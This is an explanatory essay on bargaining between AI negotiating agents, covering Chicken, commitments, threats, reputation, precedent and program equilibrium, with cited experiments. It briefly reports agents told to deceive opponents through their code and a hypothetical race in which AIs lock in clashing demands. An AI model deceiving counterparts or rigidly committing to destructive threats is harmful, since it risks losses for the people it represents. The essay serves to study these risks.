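# Commitment, threats and automatic safeguards in bargaining between AI agents

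## Why can two agents who both want a deal end in disaster?

In bargaining between AI agents, each side has a program, usually built on a large language model, that makes offers, answers the other side's offers and decides when to accept. Most of the theory comes from economists and strategists who, from the 1950s on, wrote about people, firms and governments. They also posed the central puzzle of how two sides can both prefer almost any deal to no deal, know this about each other, and still fail to make one.

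Suppose a manufacturer needs a batch of parts by Friday and one supplier has them. Each company leaves the negotiation to an agent. The deal would earn the companies $2,000 in total, and the price determines how they split it. A middling price gives each company $1,000, but each has told its agent to insist on a price that gives it the whole $2,000. If one agent insists and the other gives way, the first agent's company gets $2,000 and the other breaks even. If neither gives way by Friday, the manufacturer's production line stops, the supplier is left with parts cut to a size nobody else wants, and each company loses $9,000.

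Both agents worked properly and did what their owners asked. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict when those people's interests diverge. In such situations, where interests only partly align, they use "conflict" for any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. The missed Friday is a clear case because every other outcome would have been better for both companies.

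The parts and prices are invented, but companies already use AI agents to negotiate. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes how companies that deploy such agents are still working out how much authority to give them. So far, at least in experiments, the agents seldom fail to agree. Liang and Xu had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate a supply contract with one another 9,840 times, and 98.9% of the negotiations ended in a deal. Much of the loss came from delay, as the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

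It is also unclear how much an order to insist changes what an agent does. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without consulting them, and closed 186 deals in the market whose deals were honoured. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether their items sold, or to the price once Anthropic allowed for those sellers' higher asking prices. In a later Anthropic test, a virtual book market that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo described in *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, agents ordered to bargain hard got somewhat better deals. But failing to agree did little harm in the office market, because employees kept whatever didn't sell. The harder cases are those like the Friday order, where failing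 to agree hurts both sides more than giving way would.

### The basic terms

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling uses "bargaining" broadly. The term covers wage and tariff talks, but also tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other's behaviour and act on what they expect. Two drivers whose dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one are bargaining over who backs up. Schelling sets aside the search for arrangements that benefit everyone and concentrates on the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other.

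In that part, he argued, nothing in the situation itself determines where the two sides will settle. Both prefer any agreement within a certain range to no agreement. So whatever a side demands, it would accept a little less rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows this. Each side gives way only if it believes the other will not, so what each does depends on what it expects the other to do.

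A *commitment* is a step that a side takes beforehand to remove or penalise some of its own later options. In Schelling's example, which fits software well, a buyer's agent has authority to pay at most $16,000, and the directors who could raise the limit cannot meet for months. A *threat* is a warning of harm if the other side does not comply. The interesting threats are those that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as a threat to ram a car that fails to give way. A threat or promise is *credible* when the other side has reason to believe that whoever made it will carry it out. *Cheap talk* is any message that carries no penalty and binds nobody. "$16,000 is our final offer" is cheap talk if the agent is still free to offer $17,000.

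*Evasion* and *guardrail* are not established terms of bargaining theory, and both carry their ordinary meaning here. *Evasion* means escaping the force of a commitment or threat. A side can do this by never receiving the message, by being known not to respond to such messages, or by going back on its own word. A *guardrail* is an automatic safeguard, such as automatic braking in a car, that steps in when disaster is about to happen and substitutes another outcome, the *fallback outcome*. Engineers use the word more loosely. Liang and Xu count approval layers, profit checks and human sign-off among the guardrails of a purchasing system, and most of these stop an agent from signing a bad contract rather than from missing a good one.

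### The game and its two obvious solutions

The Friday negotiation shrinks to a single choice that both agents make at the same moment. To *hold* is to insist on the larger share, and to *yield* is to give way. With $1,000 as the unit, and the buyer's result first in each cell, the payoffs are:

| | Seller's agent yields | Seller's agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
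| **Buyer's agent holds** | 2, 0 | −9, −9 |

This kind of game is called Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The bottom right cell is the *crash*.

The standard approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side's choice is its best reply to the other's. Both agents yielding is not an equilibrium, because either could get 2 instead of 1 by holding. Both holding, which leads to the crash, is not one either, because either agent could get 0 instead of −9 by yielding. The other two outcomes, in which one agent holds and the other yields, are both equilibria, because the holder would drop from 2 to 1 by switching and the yielder would drop from 0 to −9.

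There are thus two equilibria in which one side yields, and each favors a different side. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that suits its own owner, both hold firm and the result is disaster. This can happen even when both agents want a deal, understand the payoffs and bear no malice.

People often get past this sort of deadlock by using some detail that both notice. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's background paper for that year's award, gives the example of a tiny difference in payoffs, which may lead both players to expect that the one with more to gain will hold firm. Experiments are needed to find out which details work, because the payoffs alone do not determine this.

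Language models may bring their own bargaining habits. When Liang and Xu let models from the same provider bargain with each other, the buyer kept on average 70% of the gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. If a Qwen buyer demands its usual 70% and an OpenAI seller its usual 60%, they start out 30 points over the total. Liang and Xu's agents had many rounds to close such gaps and nearly always did, but in a game with one move, the same mismatch leads to a crash.

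### When neither side knows who will yield

Without a shared cue, a third equilibrium is more plausible, the *mixed equilibrium*, in which each agent holds with some probability. An agent will randomise between two moves only if both are equally good for it on average, because otherwise it would always choose the better one.

Call the probability that the other side holds *p*, and the loss in a crash *c*, which is 9 in the table. An agent that holds gets 2 when the other yields and −*c* when the other holds:

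hold: 2(1 − *p*) − *cp*

An agent that yields gets 1 when the other yields and 0 when the other holds:

yield: 1(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 1 − *p*

Setting the two equal gives 2 − 2*p* − *cp* = 1 − *p*. Collecting the terms in *p* leaves 1 = *p*(1 + *c*), and so

*p* = 1/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 9, each side holds with probability 0.1, so both hold at once with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 100 plays on average. In 18 plays out of 100 one side wins the larger share, and in the other 81 both yield. Each side's average payoff is 1 − *p* = 0.9, a little less than the 1 it would get if both could be relied on to yield. An owner whose agent negotiates only once gets 2, 1, 0 or −9.

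Nobody has to program an agent to roll dice for this to matter. It is enough that each side is unsure of the other. A supplier that meets a new customer's agent, and knows only that about one such agent in ten has orders to hold, faces exactly the sum above. (The crash rate of one in 100 also happens to sit close to the 1.1% of negotiations that failed in Liang and Xu's experiment. That is a coincidence, since the −9 is a choice made for illustration.)

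By this formula, a worse crash makes the equilibrium safer. If *c* were 1, each side would hold half the time, they would crash in one play out of four, and each would expect a payoff of only 0.5. If *c* were 99, each would hold once in 100 plays, they would crash once in 10,000, and each would expect 0.99. The agents hold less often when they have more to lose from a crash, so a safeguard that makes the crash milder could make crashes more frequent.

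The crash rate also depends on the winner's and loser's payoffs. In the Nobel Prize paper, two countries play Chicken over territory, and the advice for avoiding war is to contain the winner's gain and, equally important, to improve what the loser gets. With the numbers used here, containing the winner's gain works much better. Cutting the winner's payoff from 2 to 1.5 lowers the crash rate from one in 100 to one in 361, while raising the loser's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers it only to about one in 110. Crashing is already so much worse than yielding that an extra half unit for the loser hardly changes the comparison.

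### Why this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game about failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects would both do well by staying silent, but each does better by informing on the other. As in Chicken, both sides would gain if both showed restraint. But an agent that is certain the other will hold should yield in Chicken, where it then gets 0 rather than −9, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it should also hold, which means informing.

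Changing the payoff for a crash can turn one game into the other. The Nobel Prize paper mentions countries for which war is less bad than the humiliation of standing by while the other country mobilises. In the table above, suppose a crash gives each side 0.5 instead of −9. Holding is then better whether the other side yields (2 against 1) or holds (0.5 against 0), so both hold and get 0.5 each, though they would have got 1 each if both had yielded.

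The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken also call for different solutions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the players lack trust, and a promise that the other side can rely on helps. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes a driver who is blocking the cars behind him while he waits for a parking space. He would gladly let them pass if he could be sure that none of them would take the space. Showing firmness doesn't help him. In Chicken, firmness can win because the other side would rather yield than crash, which is why commitments and threats matter so much there.

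Most disputes like the Friday one are games of Chicken. If the supplier's agent knew for certain that the buyer's agent could not move, it would sign and break even rather than lose $9,000. I don't think this holds for every commercial dispute, though, and the usual exception involves reputation. Schelling noted the universal excuse that if you do a favour for one person, you would have to do it for everyone. A supplier that expects twenty other customers to hear about the concession and ask for the same may lose more than $9,000 by yielding. If so, it does better to hold firm whatever the buyer does, and a buyer who understands this will yield.

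### What the small game leaves out

Real agents have more than the game's two moves. They can ask for 60% or 55%, lower their demands gradually, or add a delivery date to the bargain. They can also pay each other, which the game forbids. Schelling remarked that deadlock on a narrow road is worse because drivers have no custom of bidding for the right of way.

The predictions depend on the number of moves. If neither side lost anything from failure (*c* = 0), the formula would predict that both sides always hold and never agree. Agents that can make repeated offers do better than that.

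Private information is a larger omission. Both agents in the game know all the payoffs, whereas in Liang and Xu's experiment only the buyer knew how strong demand was. If the manufacturer has spare parts in a warehouse, a missed Friday does it little harm, so it can hold. If it has none, it has a strong incentive to pretend that it does. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists this incentive to misrepresent among the causes of conflict between agents, along with shifts in relative power and indivisible prizes.

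The two sides are also evenly matched in the table, but in practice one agent is often the better negotiator. In Anthropic's office market, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger Claude model was selling and for $38 when the weaker one was. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experimental study of consumer markets, also found that people with less capable agents lose money to those with stronger ones.

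Finally, there are only two parties. If a second supplier had the right parts in stock, the manufacturer could buy them there on Thursday night and would no longer need the first supplier, even if that supplier's agent kept holding out.

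## When does committing first win, and when does it cause a clash?

In the Friday negotiation, an agent that is unsure of the other side can expect $900 whichever move it makes. Suppose the buyer's agent rules out yielding, one of its two moves, before the negotiation starts, and the seller's agent learns of this. The seller's agent then yields to avoid a crash, and the buyer gets the whole $2,000.

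A commuter choosing his own route gains nothing when a road closes, since he could always have avoided it. In bargaining, losing an option can help because the other side's choice depends on which options remain. Schelling built his essay around this point, arguing that intelligence, wealth and the freedom to change course can all be handicaps in a negotiation, because an opponent who knows you can concede will wait for you to do so. He borrowed a phrase from accident law, the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the oncoming driver, who has to swerve, provided he has noticed.

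Schelling's main example is a house that a buyer values at $20,000. The buyer wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000, which is false. He makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

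Committing works only if the buyer commits before the seller does, the seller sees the commitment, and nobody can undo it. In the Friday game, if the seller's agent has already locked itself into holding, a buyer's agent that does the same gets −9 instead of the 0 it could have had. If the buyer's agent commits in secret, the seller's agent still holds one time in ten, so the buyer expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the same as before. If the buyer's agent can drop its commitment whenever it likes, the commitment is cheap talk.

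A penalty also has to be larger than the loss from a crash. In the Friday game that loss is $9,000, so a $5,000 forfeit would fail. An agent facing a certain crash would still rather yield and pay the $5,000, and a seller's agent that works this out has no reason to give way.

A commitment can also fail if the third party agrees to cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Vague wording also weakens a commitment. Suppose a company orders its agent to hold "unless circumstances clearly require otherwise". The other side knows that when Friday comes, both companies will want to find that circumstances require otherwise. For the same reason, Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little as possible to judgment,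 even if this means drawing the line at an arbitrary but visible point.

### When both sides can commit

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, since the other side can only take it or leave it. He then made the two sides bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the post arrives, and by then it may have signed an offer of its own. If the two don't fit, there is no sale, although either side would have accepted the other's terms had it read them in time. (Someone known to be out of reach of the post has the advantage here, because no letter can deter him.)

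After such a clash, both sides would like to undo their commitments. But each way of undoing them leads to a different deal, so they also have to bargain over which way to use.

Real commitments are seldom this firm, and both sides may be unsure how firm they are. A union leader who has spent weeks telling members that anything below a $2 wage is a betrayal might survive accepting $1.60, or might not. The economist Vincent Crawford modelled this uncertainty in 1982. In his model, two sides demand shares at the same moment. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each side decides whether to stick to its demand or back down and accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a penalty, and each side learns only its own penalty, after it has made its demand. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that disagreement can occur in this model, and that every equilibrium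 carries some risk of it when a high penalty is unlikely.

Weak commitments, where a high cost of backing down is unlikely, are the ones that guarantee some risk of a clash. A tough demand then carries little risk for the side making it, because the other side will probably be able to back down, and if it can't, the first side probably can. Both sides therefore make tough demands, and occasionally both find that backing down is too costly. Uncertainty about these costs matters to this result. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), the outcome is efficient in later models where both sides know the costs of backing down and nothing is left to chance. Commitment in those models typically affects only how much each side gets.

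Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008 by assuming that attempting to commit has a small cost. Two sides divide a surplus, and each either pays to commit to some share or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the surplus by some custom, such as half each. If they commit to shares that add up to more than the surplus, they get nothing. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument in two steps. Nobody should pay to commit to half or less, because a flexible agent does at least as well and saves the cost. So each side knows the other will either stay flexible or demand more than half.

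Now take an agent that is thinking of committing to 60%. It could instead commit to 100% six times out of ten and stay flexible the other four. Against a flexible opponent, the commitments to 100% already bring in 60% on average, and it also gets half the surplus in the other four cases. Against an opponent that has committed to more than half, the commitment to 60% fails anyway, and the agent pays for a commitment less often. The same reasoning eliminates every commitment short of the whole surplus. (It assumes that an agent values a share in proportion to its size.)

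If commitments never fail, either side may end up with everything, or both may gamble, with a high chance of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* below one, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to claim everything and clash with probability *q*². They try even when *q* is 0.9, because a side that faces a demand for the whole surplus gets nothing whether it yields or not. The result is different in the Friday game, where a clash is far worse than yielding.

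### Weak commitments in the Friday game

Suppose each agent may try to commit to holding, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the other. Both agents then see which attempts succeeded. An agent that is not committed, because its attempt failed or it made none, yields to an opponent that is. If neither is committed, they play the mixed equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 0.9.

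An attempt makes a difference only if it sticks. If the other agent is still free, sticking brings 2 instead of 0.9, a gain of 1.1. If the other agent's attempt has stuck too, it brings −9 instead of 0, a loss of 9. Against an opponent that is also trying, an attempt therefore pays when

1.1(1 − *s*) > 9*s*,

which means when *s* is below 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109. Against an opponent that isn't trying, it always pays. Below 0.109, then, trying is the dominant choice, the better one whatever the other agent does.

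Take *s* = 0.1. Both agents try. Both attempts stick once in 100 plays, each agent's attempt sticks alone 9 times in 100, and neither sticks 81 times in 100. Each agent expects

0.01 × (−9) + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.82,

where it would have had 0.9 if commitment had been impossible. Crashes rise from 1 in 100 to about 1.8, of which 1 comes from the double commitment and the rest from plays in which both attempts failed and both agents held anyway. The table compares this case with one in which half of all attempts stick.

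| | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither tries** | 0.90 each | 0.90 each |
| **Only one tries** | 1.01 for that agent, 0.81 for the other | 1.45 for that agent, 0.45 for the other |
| **Both try** | 0.82 each | −1.53 each |

With *s* = 0.1, the choice whether to try is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both agents end up worse off than if neither could commit. The harm disappears when attempts almost never work. Below an *s* of about 0.02, both agents gain slightly, because a commitment by one side settles who yields and both sides very rarely commit at once. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur proves a similar result for a richer kind of bargaining. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that divides the gains according to each side's bargaining power.

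With *s* = 0.5, an agent that expects the other to try to commit should not try itself, since its expected payoff is 0.45 if it holds back and −1.53 if it tries. Choosing whether to commit is then itself a game of Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent ends up locked in with probability 0.109. This probability is the same for every *s* above the threshold, since agents try less often when commitments are more reliable. Each agent still expects about 0.80, and crashes occur about 2 times in 100. Schelling anticipated this when he wrote that the danger of simultaneous commitment would itself deter people from committing.

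In the models so far, a commitment either holds or fails at once. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off at random over time and let negotiators make new ones once the old ones lapse. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses, at which point they agree. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

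### Waiting out an opponent who may be stubborn

A negotiator doesn't need a real commitment if the other side thinks it might have one. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this in 2000 by assuming that each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Everyone else can give in at any time, but can also imitate the stubborn type and hope that the other side gives in first. The two sides announce their demands, then hold out until one concedes. Waiting makes the surplus worth less to both.

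*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) describes the equilibrium, in which at most one side concedes with positive probability at the very start. After that, both concede at constant rates. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be the stubborn type, until both sides become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. By then any side that was only pretending to be stubborn has conceded, and two stubborn types never agree.

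Suppose two agents each demand 60% of a surplus, and each day of delay reduces what an agent eventually gets by 1%. An agent that concedes receives the remaining 40%. If it waits another day, it loses 1% of that, or 0.4 points, but gains 20 points if the other concedes first. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good when the other has a 2% chance of conceding each day. If each agent had a 1-in-100 chance at the start of being stubborn, meaning that it would never concede, the waiting can last up to 230 days. An agent that is only pretending to be stubborn expects to get no more than the 40% it could have had by conceding on the first day, so the pair loses a fifth of the surplus to delay on average.

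The agent would do better to ask for less. Suppose it demands 50% while the other still demands 60%. By the same arithmetic, the modest agent now concedes at 5% a day and the greedy one at 4%. Because a pretender with a modest demand gives in sooner, each day of holding out is stronger evidence that the modest agent is stubborn, and its reputation grows faster. Both reputations still have to reach certainty at the same time, so the greedy agent has to make up for its slower growth by often conceding at once. It does so with a probability of about 60% if one agent in 100 is stubborn, and 94% if one in a million is. This is why, as Ekmekci and Zhang report, the outcome typically becomes efficient as stubborn types become rare. If the stubborn types also make a wide range of demands, the split then depends only on how impatient the two sides are.

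Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds another reason to make moderate demands. The model has no stubborn types, but a side that concedes incurs a penalty, and how firmly each side is committed depends on the demands. A modest demand leaves the opponent more room to back down than an extreme one does. Bargainers who know each other well enough to rule out wasteful outcomes agree immediately.

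Calling in an arbitrator doesn't always help. In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, a party can force a decision by a court, which rules for a party that has evidence and against one that doesn't. A party with a sound claim goes to court once it has collected its evidence, so each day that a party doesn't go suggests that it has none. Having this option can therefore weaken a party. If both sides can reach the court quickly enough, there may be equilibria in which neither ever builds a reputation and the negotiation goes on forever.

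### The race to commit

AIs could face a version of Schelling's crossed-letters problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflicts between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, but the other can verify this only after a delay. Both may therefore lock in the demand before seeing what the other has done, and their demands would then add up to 120% of the resource. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that AIs will be able to make commitments that others can check.

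Even a small chance of such a clash can leave both sides worse off than if neither could commit. Suppose the two Friday agents race to commit to holding, and each is equally likely to be first. With probability *q*, both lock in before either sees the other's commitment. Otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser 0, so each agent expects 1 − 10*q* overall. This is more than the 0.9 they had without any commitments only if *q* is below one in 100. If each agent locks in at a random moment during the same hour and verifying a commitment takes three minutes, *q* is nearly one in ten, and each company can expect $25 from a deal worth $2,000.

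Agents racing to commit each try to act slightly before the other, rather than at a random moment, so both lock in at the first opportunity. Even the shortest delay in learning of the other's commitment is then enough for a clash. An agent that was sure the other would lock in immediately would do better to wait and yield. The danger is that each expects the other to wait.

An agent can promise to withdraw its demand if the two sides' demands clash, but an opponent that knows about the promise has reason to demand more. Say the buyer's agent locks in a demand for 60%, but will drop to 40% if it finds that the seller's agent has locked in something incompatible. The seller's agent gets 40% by asking for 40% and 60% by asking for 60%, so it will ask for 60%. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that AIs may foresee this exploitation and keep their commitments unconditional. If both agents promise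 to withdraw, neither has much reason to moderate its opening demand, and they still have to settle which of them gives way. Programs that read each other before acting can attach more careful conditions, but those conditions must not reward the opponent for causing the clash.

### When past deals set the terms of the next one

If the manufacturer and the supplier need a new deal every week, a company that gives in this Friday also risks profit in later weeks, because the other side will treat the result as the normal price. In Pei's 2025 model, this added risk can make both sides more moderate, though one might expect it to make them more stubborn and clashes more frequent.

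In every period, two players divide a surplus. Each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, that period's surplus is destroyed. If only one player commits, it gets the share it committed to. If both stay flexible, they repeat the *status quo*, the last division that went through.

When the players' own deals have no effect on the status quo, Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument applies in every period, and nobody ever commits to demanding less than everything. Much of the loss comes from lopsided divisions rather than clashes, because Pei assumes that each extra slice is worth less to a player than the one before. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, two halves are worth 0.71 each, or 1.41 together, while the whole is worth only 1 to a player who takes it all.

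When deals set precedents, players are patient and commitment costs very little, there are equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player that starts from an equal split could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, but the other player might then claim everything, and that claim would become the new status quo. Committing to half guards against this. However, the players can't be certain to commit to half in equilibrium. If each were sure that the other would do so, both would rather stay flexible to save the cost, and then either could gain by claiming everything. So in these equilibria each player occasionally stays flexible and occasionally claims the whole surplus, with probabilities that shrink towards zero as the players become more patient and commitment becomes less costly.

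These equilibria don't rely on threats to waste the surplus as punishment, which the players would be tempted to cancel when the time came. That makes them more plausible than many cooperative outcomes in repeated games. But Pei proves only that efficient equilibria exist. The same game also has wasteful equilibria, and the proof doesn't show that two newly paired agents would reach an efficient one.

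People seem to settle on equal demands even without precedents. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, pairs divided €12. One person proposed a division, the other accepted or refused, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the computer enforced. A purely selfish responder should have demanded €10, but participants demanded about half, or slightly more. When both sides could commit at the same time, responders stayed even closer to half, and so did proposers, who in theory had nothing to gain by committing. In the late rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost no money, whereas pairs without commitments kept losing some to refused offers.

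Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. Neither comes from the payoffs, so agents that lack a shared idea of a fair split can't count on the same result. It is also unclear whether fear of a clash restrains people, as Schelling expected. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to.

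### Which games commitments leave unchanged

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) examines which negotiations are safe from commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what others have committed to. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain outside their creator's control, could provide such commitments. In the simplest example, one agent has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other agent then decides whether to start a nuclear war. Normally the first agent keeps the coin, because the threat of war is empty. But if the second agent can commit beforehand to an automatic attack unless it receives the coin, the first agent hands it over.

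Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if being able to make such commitments, in any order, doesn't change the agents' equilibrium payoffs. The name comes from economic models in which a leader moves and a follower responds. A game is trivially resilient if everyone has the same favourite outcome and already reaches it. Chicken is not resilient, because either side may win without commitments, but if one agent can commit first and the other sees it, the only equilibrium left is the one in which that agent wins.

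Landis and Schwartzbach analyse two published designs for escrow, in which a neutral mechanism holds the buyer's payment until the trade is complete. One is resilient to such commitments, but in the other the seller can launch a self-executing strategy that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item it received, and so to lose its deposit. Testing a design for such weaknesses is manageable when two agents move in turn and see everything that has happened. With three or more agents it is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The work is made easier by the fact that a game that is safe when several agents can commit is also safe when fewer of them can.

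When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule also matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each party can declare before a vote that it will reject any proposal below some threshold, and the declaration binds with a given probability. If the deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste part of the surplus. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only when there are few parties and their declarations are sufficiently likely to bind. If a majority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can go ahead without a party that insists on too much.

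## What can software agents commit to that people cannot?

Schelling's letter writers clashed because each signed an offer before reading the other's. Software offers a way around this because a program's code determines what it does and can also be read by another program. In a *program game*, each side submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code and then picks a move for its owner. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard, but most later work starts from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004).

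Tennenholtz's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each does best if only the other shares, but both would rather share than have nobody share. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise refuse." The two copies match, so both share. A programmer who submits anything else is refused, and can then do no better than if nobody shared. Neither gains by switching, so the two copies form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. A person can also say "I'll share if you will", but can't hand over the reasoning that will produce the decision.

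### Why exact copying is fragile

The test in this program requires the two programs' text to match exactly, so an extra space or a renamed variable makes it fail, even if the programs would always behave alike. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two companies bought their agents from different developers, the agents would fail the test unless the companies had agreed on the exact text beforehand.

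A program can instead look for a proof of what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program called DupocBot, which searches every proof up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the reasoning seems circular, since each copy is looking for a proof that the other will find a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. A proof that the copies cooperate would cause them to cooperate, so the theorem applies, and they cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

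What a program does when it finds no proof strongly affects the outcome. CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, however long they search for proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

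Such proofs are hard to obtain outside specially written programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify arbitrary code written by an adversary. He points to an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code, and the top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

A simpler method is to run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. If that probability is 1%, two copies run about 100 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright, and every earlier simulation then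 copies that move. The exact wording of the other program no longer matters, because Oesterheld's program treats any two programs the same if they act alike.

Language models can also read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without comments or class names to guide it, and 84% when every name was scrambled. Programs that randomise were harder to predict. Code can mislead its readers, but the agents that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told to deceive opponents through their programs did not score much better than the agents they played.

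Glass uses prose instead of code. Each strategy in his game is a short document, and a language model reads both players' documents to decide whether one player shares a sum equally or takes it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that shared only with those that would share with it scored highest. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. Small differences in wording matter less in prose than in code, but the model may misread a document.

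### Conditions that depend on other conditions

A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has made a conditional commitment. Such promises can contradict each other. If two shops both offer a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Conditional promises can also fail to determine an outcome. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match each other, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect.

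*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids both problems by making each commitment depend only on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting move. A shop's advert must then give a definite price for every advert its competitor could place. In the paper's divorce example, each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses do, their lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching lawyers.

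Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, such commitments can support every possible outcome, including lotteries, in which neither side gets less than it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. Both sides can also decline to commit. Lotteries matter when only one side can win. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 draft of the same work, gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, both earn 1 if both enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise separately, as in Tennenholtz's result, the best equal outcome is an average of about 2.8 each. If they instead toss a coin to decide which one enters, they average 5 each. They can do this without a referee if each submits a random number between 0 and 1 and the fractional part of the sum decides who enters, because neither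 firm can then bias the draw through its own number.

Each side has to let the other's commitment respond to its own. Whoever sets up the system needs to know only the possible moves, not what each side would gain from them. However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that their construction needs "substantial coordination", because the lottery takes place only if both sides name the same plan.

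### The dispute moves to the choice of program

In the Friday negotiation, a program that checks whether the other program is a copy of itself can make the equal split stable. Suppose both companies submit *split*, which yields if the other program is identical to it and holds otherwise. Both programs yield, and each company gets $1,000. If the seller submits a different program, the buyer's program holds, and the seller gets at most zero.

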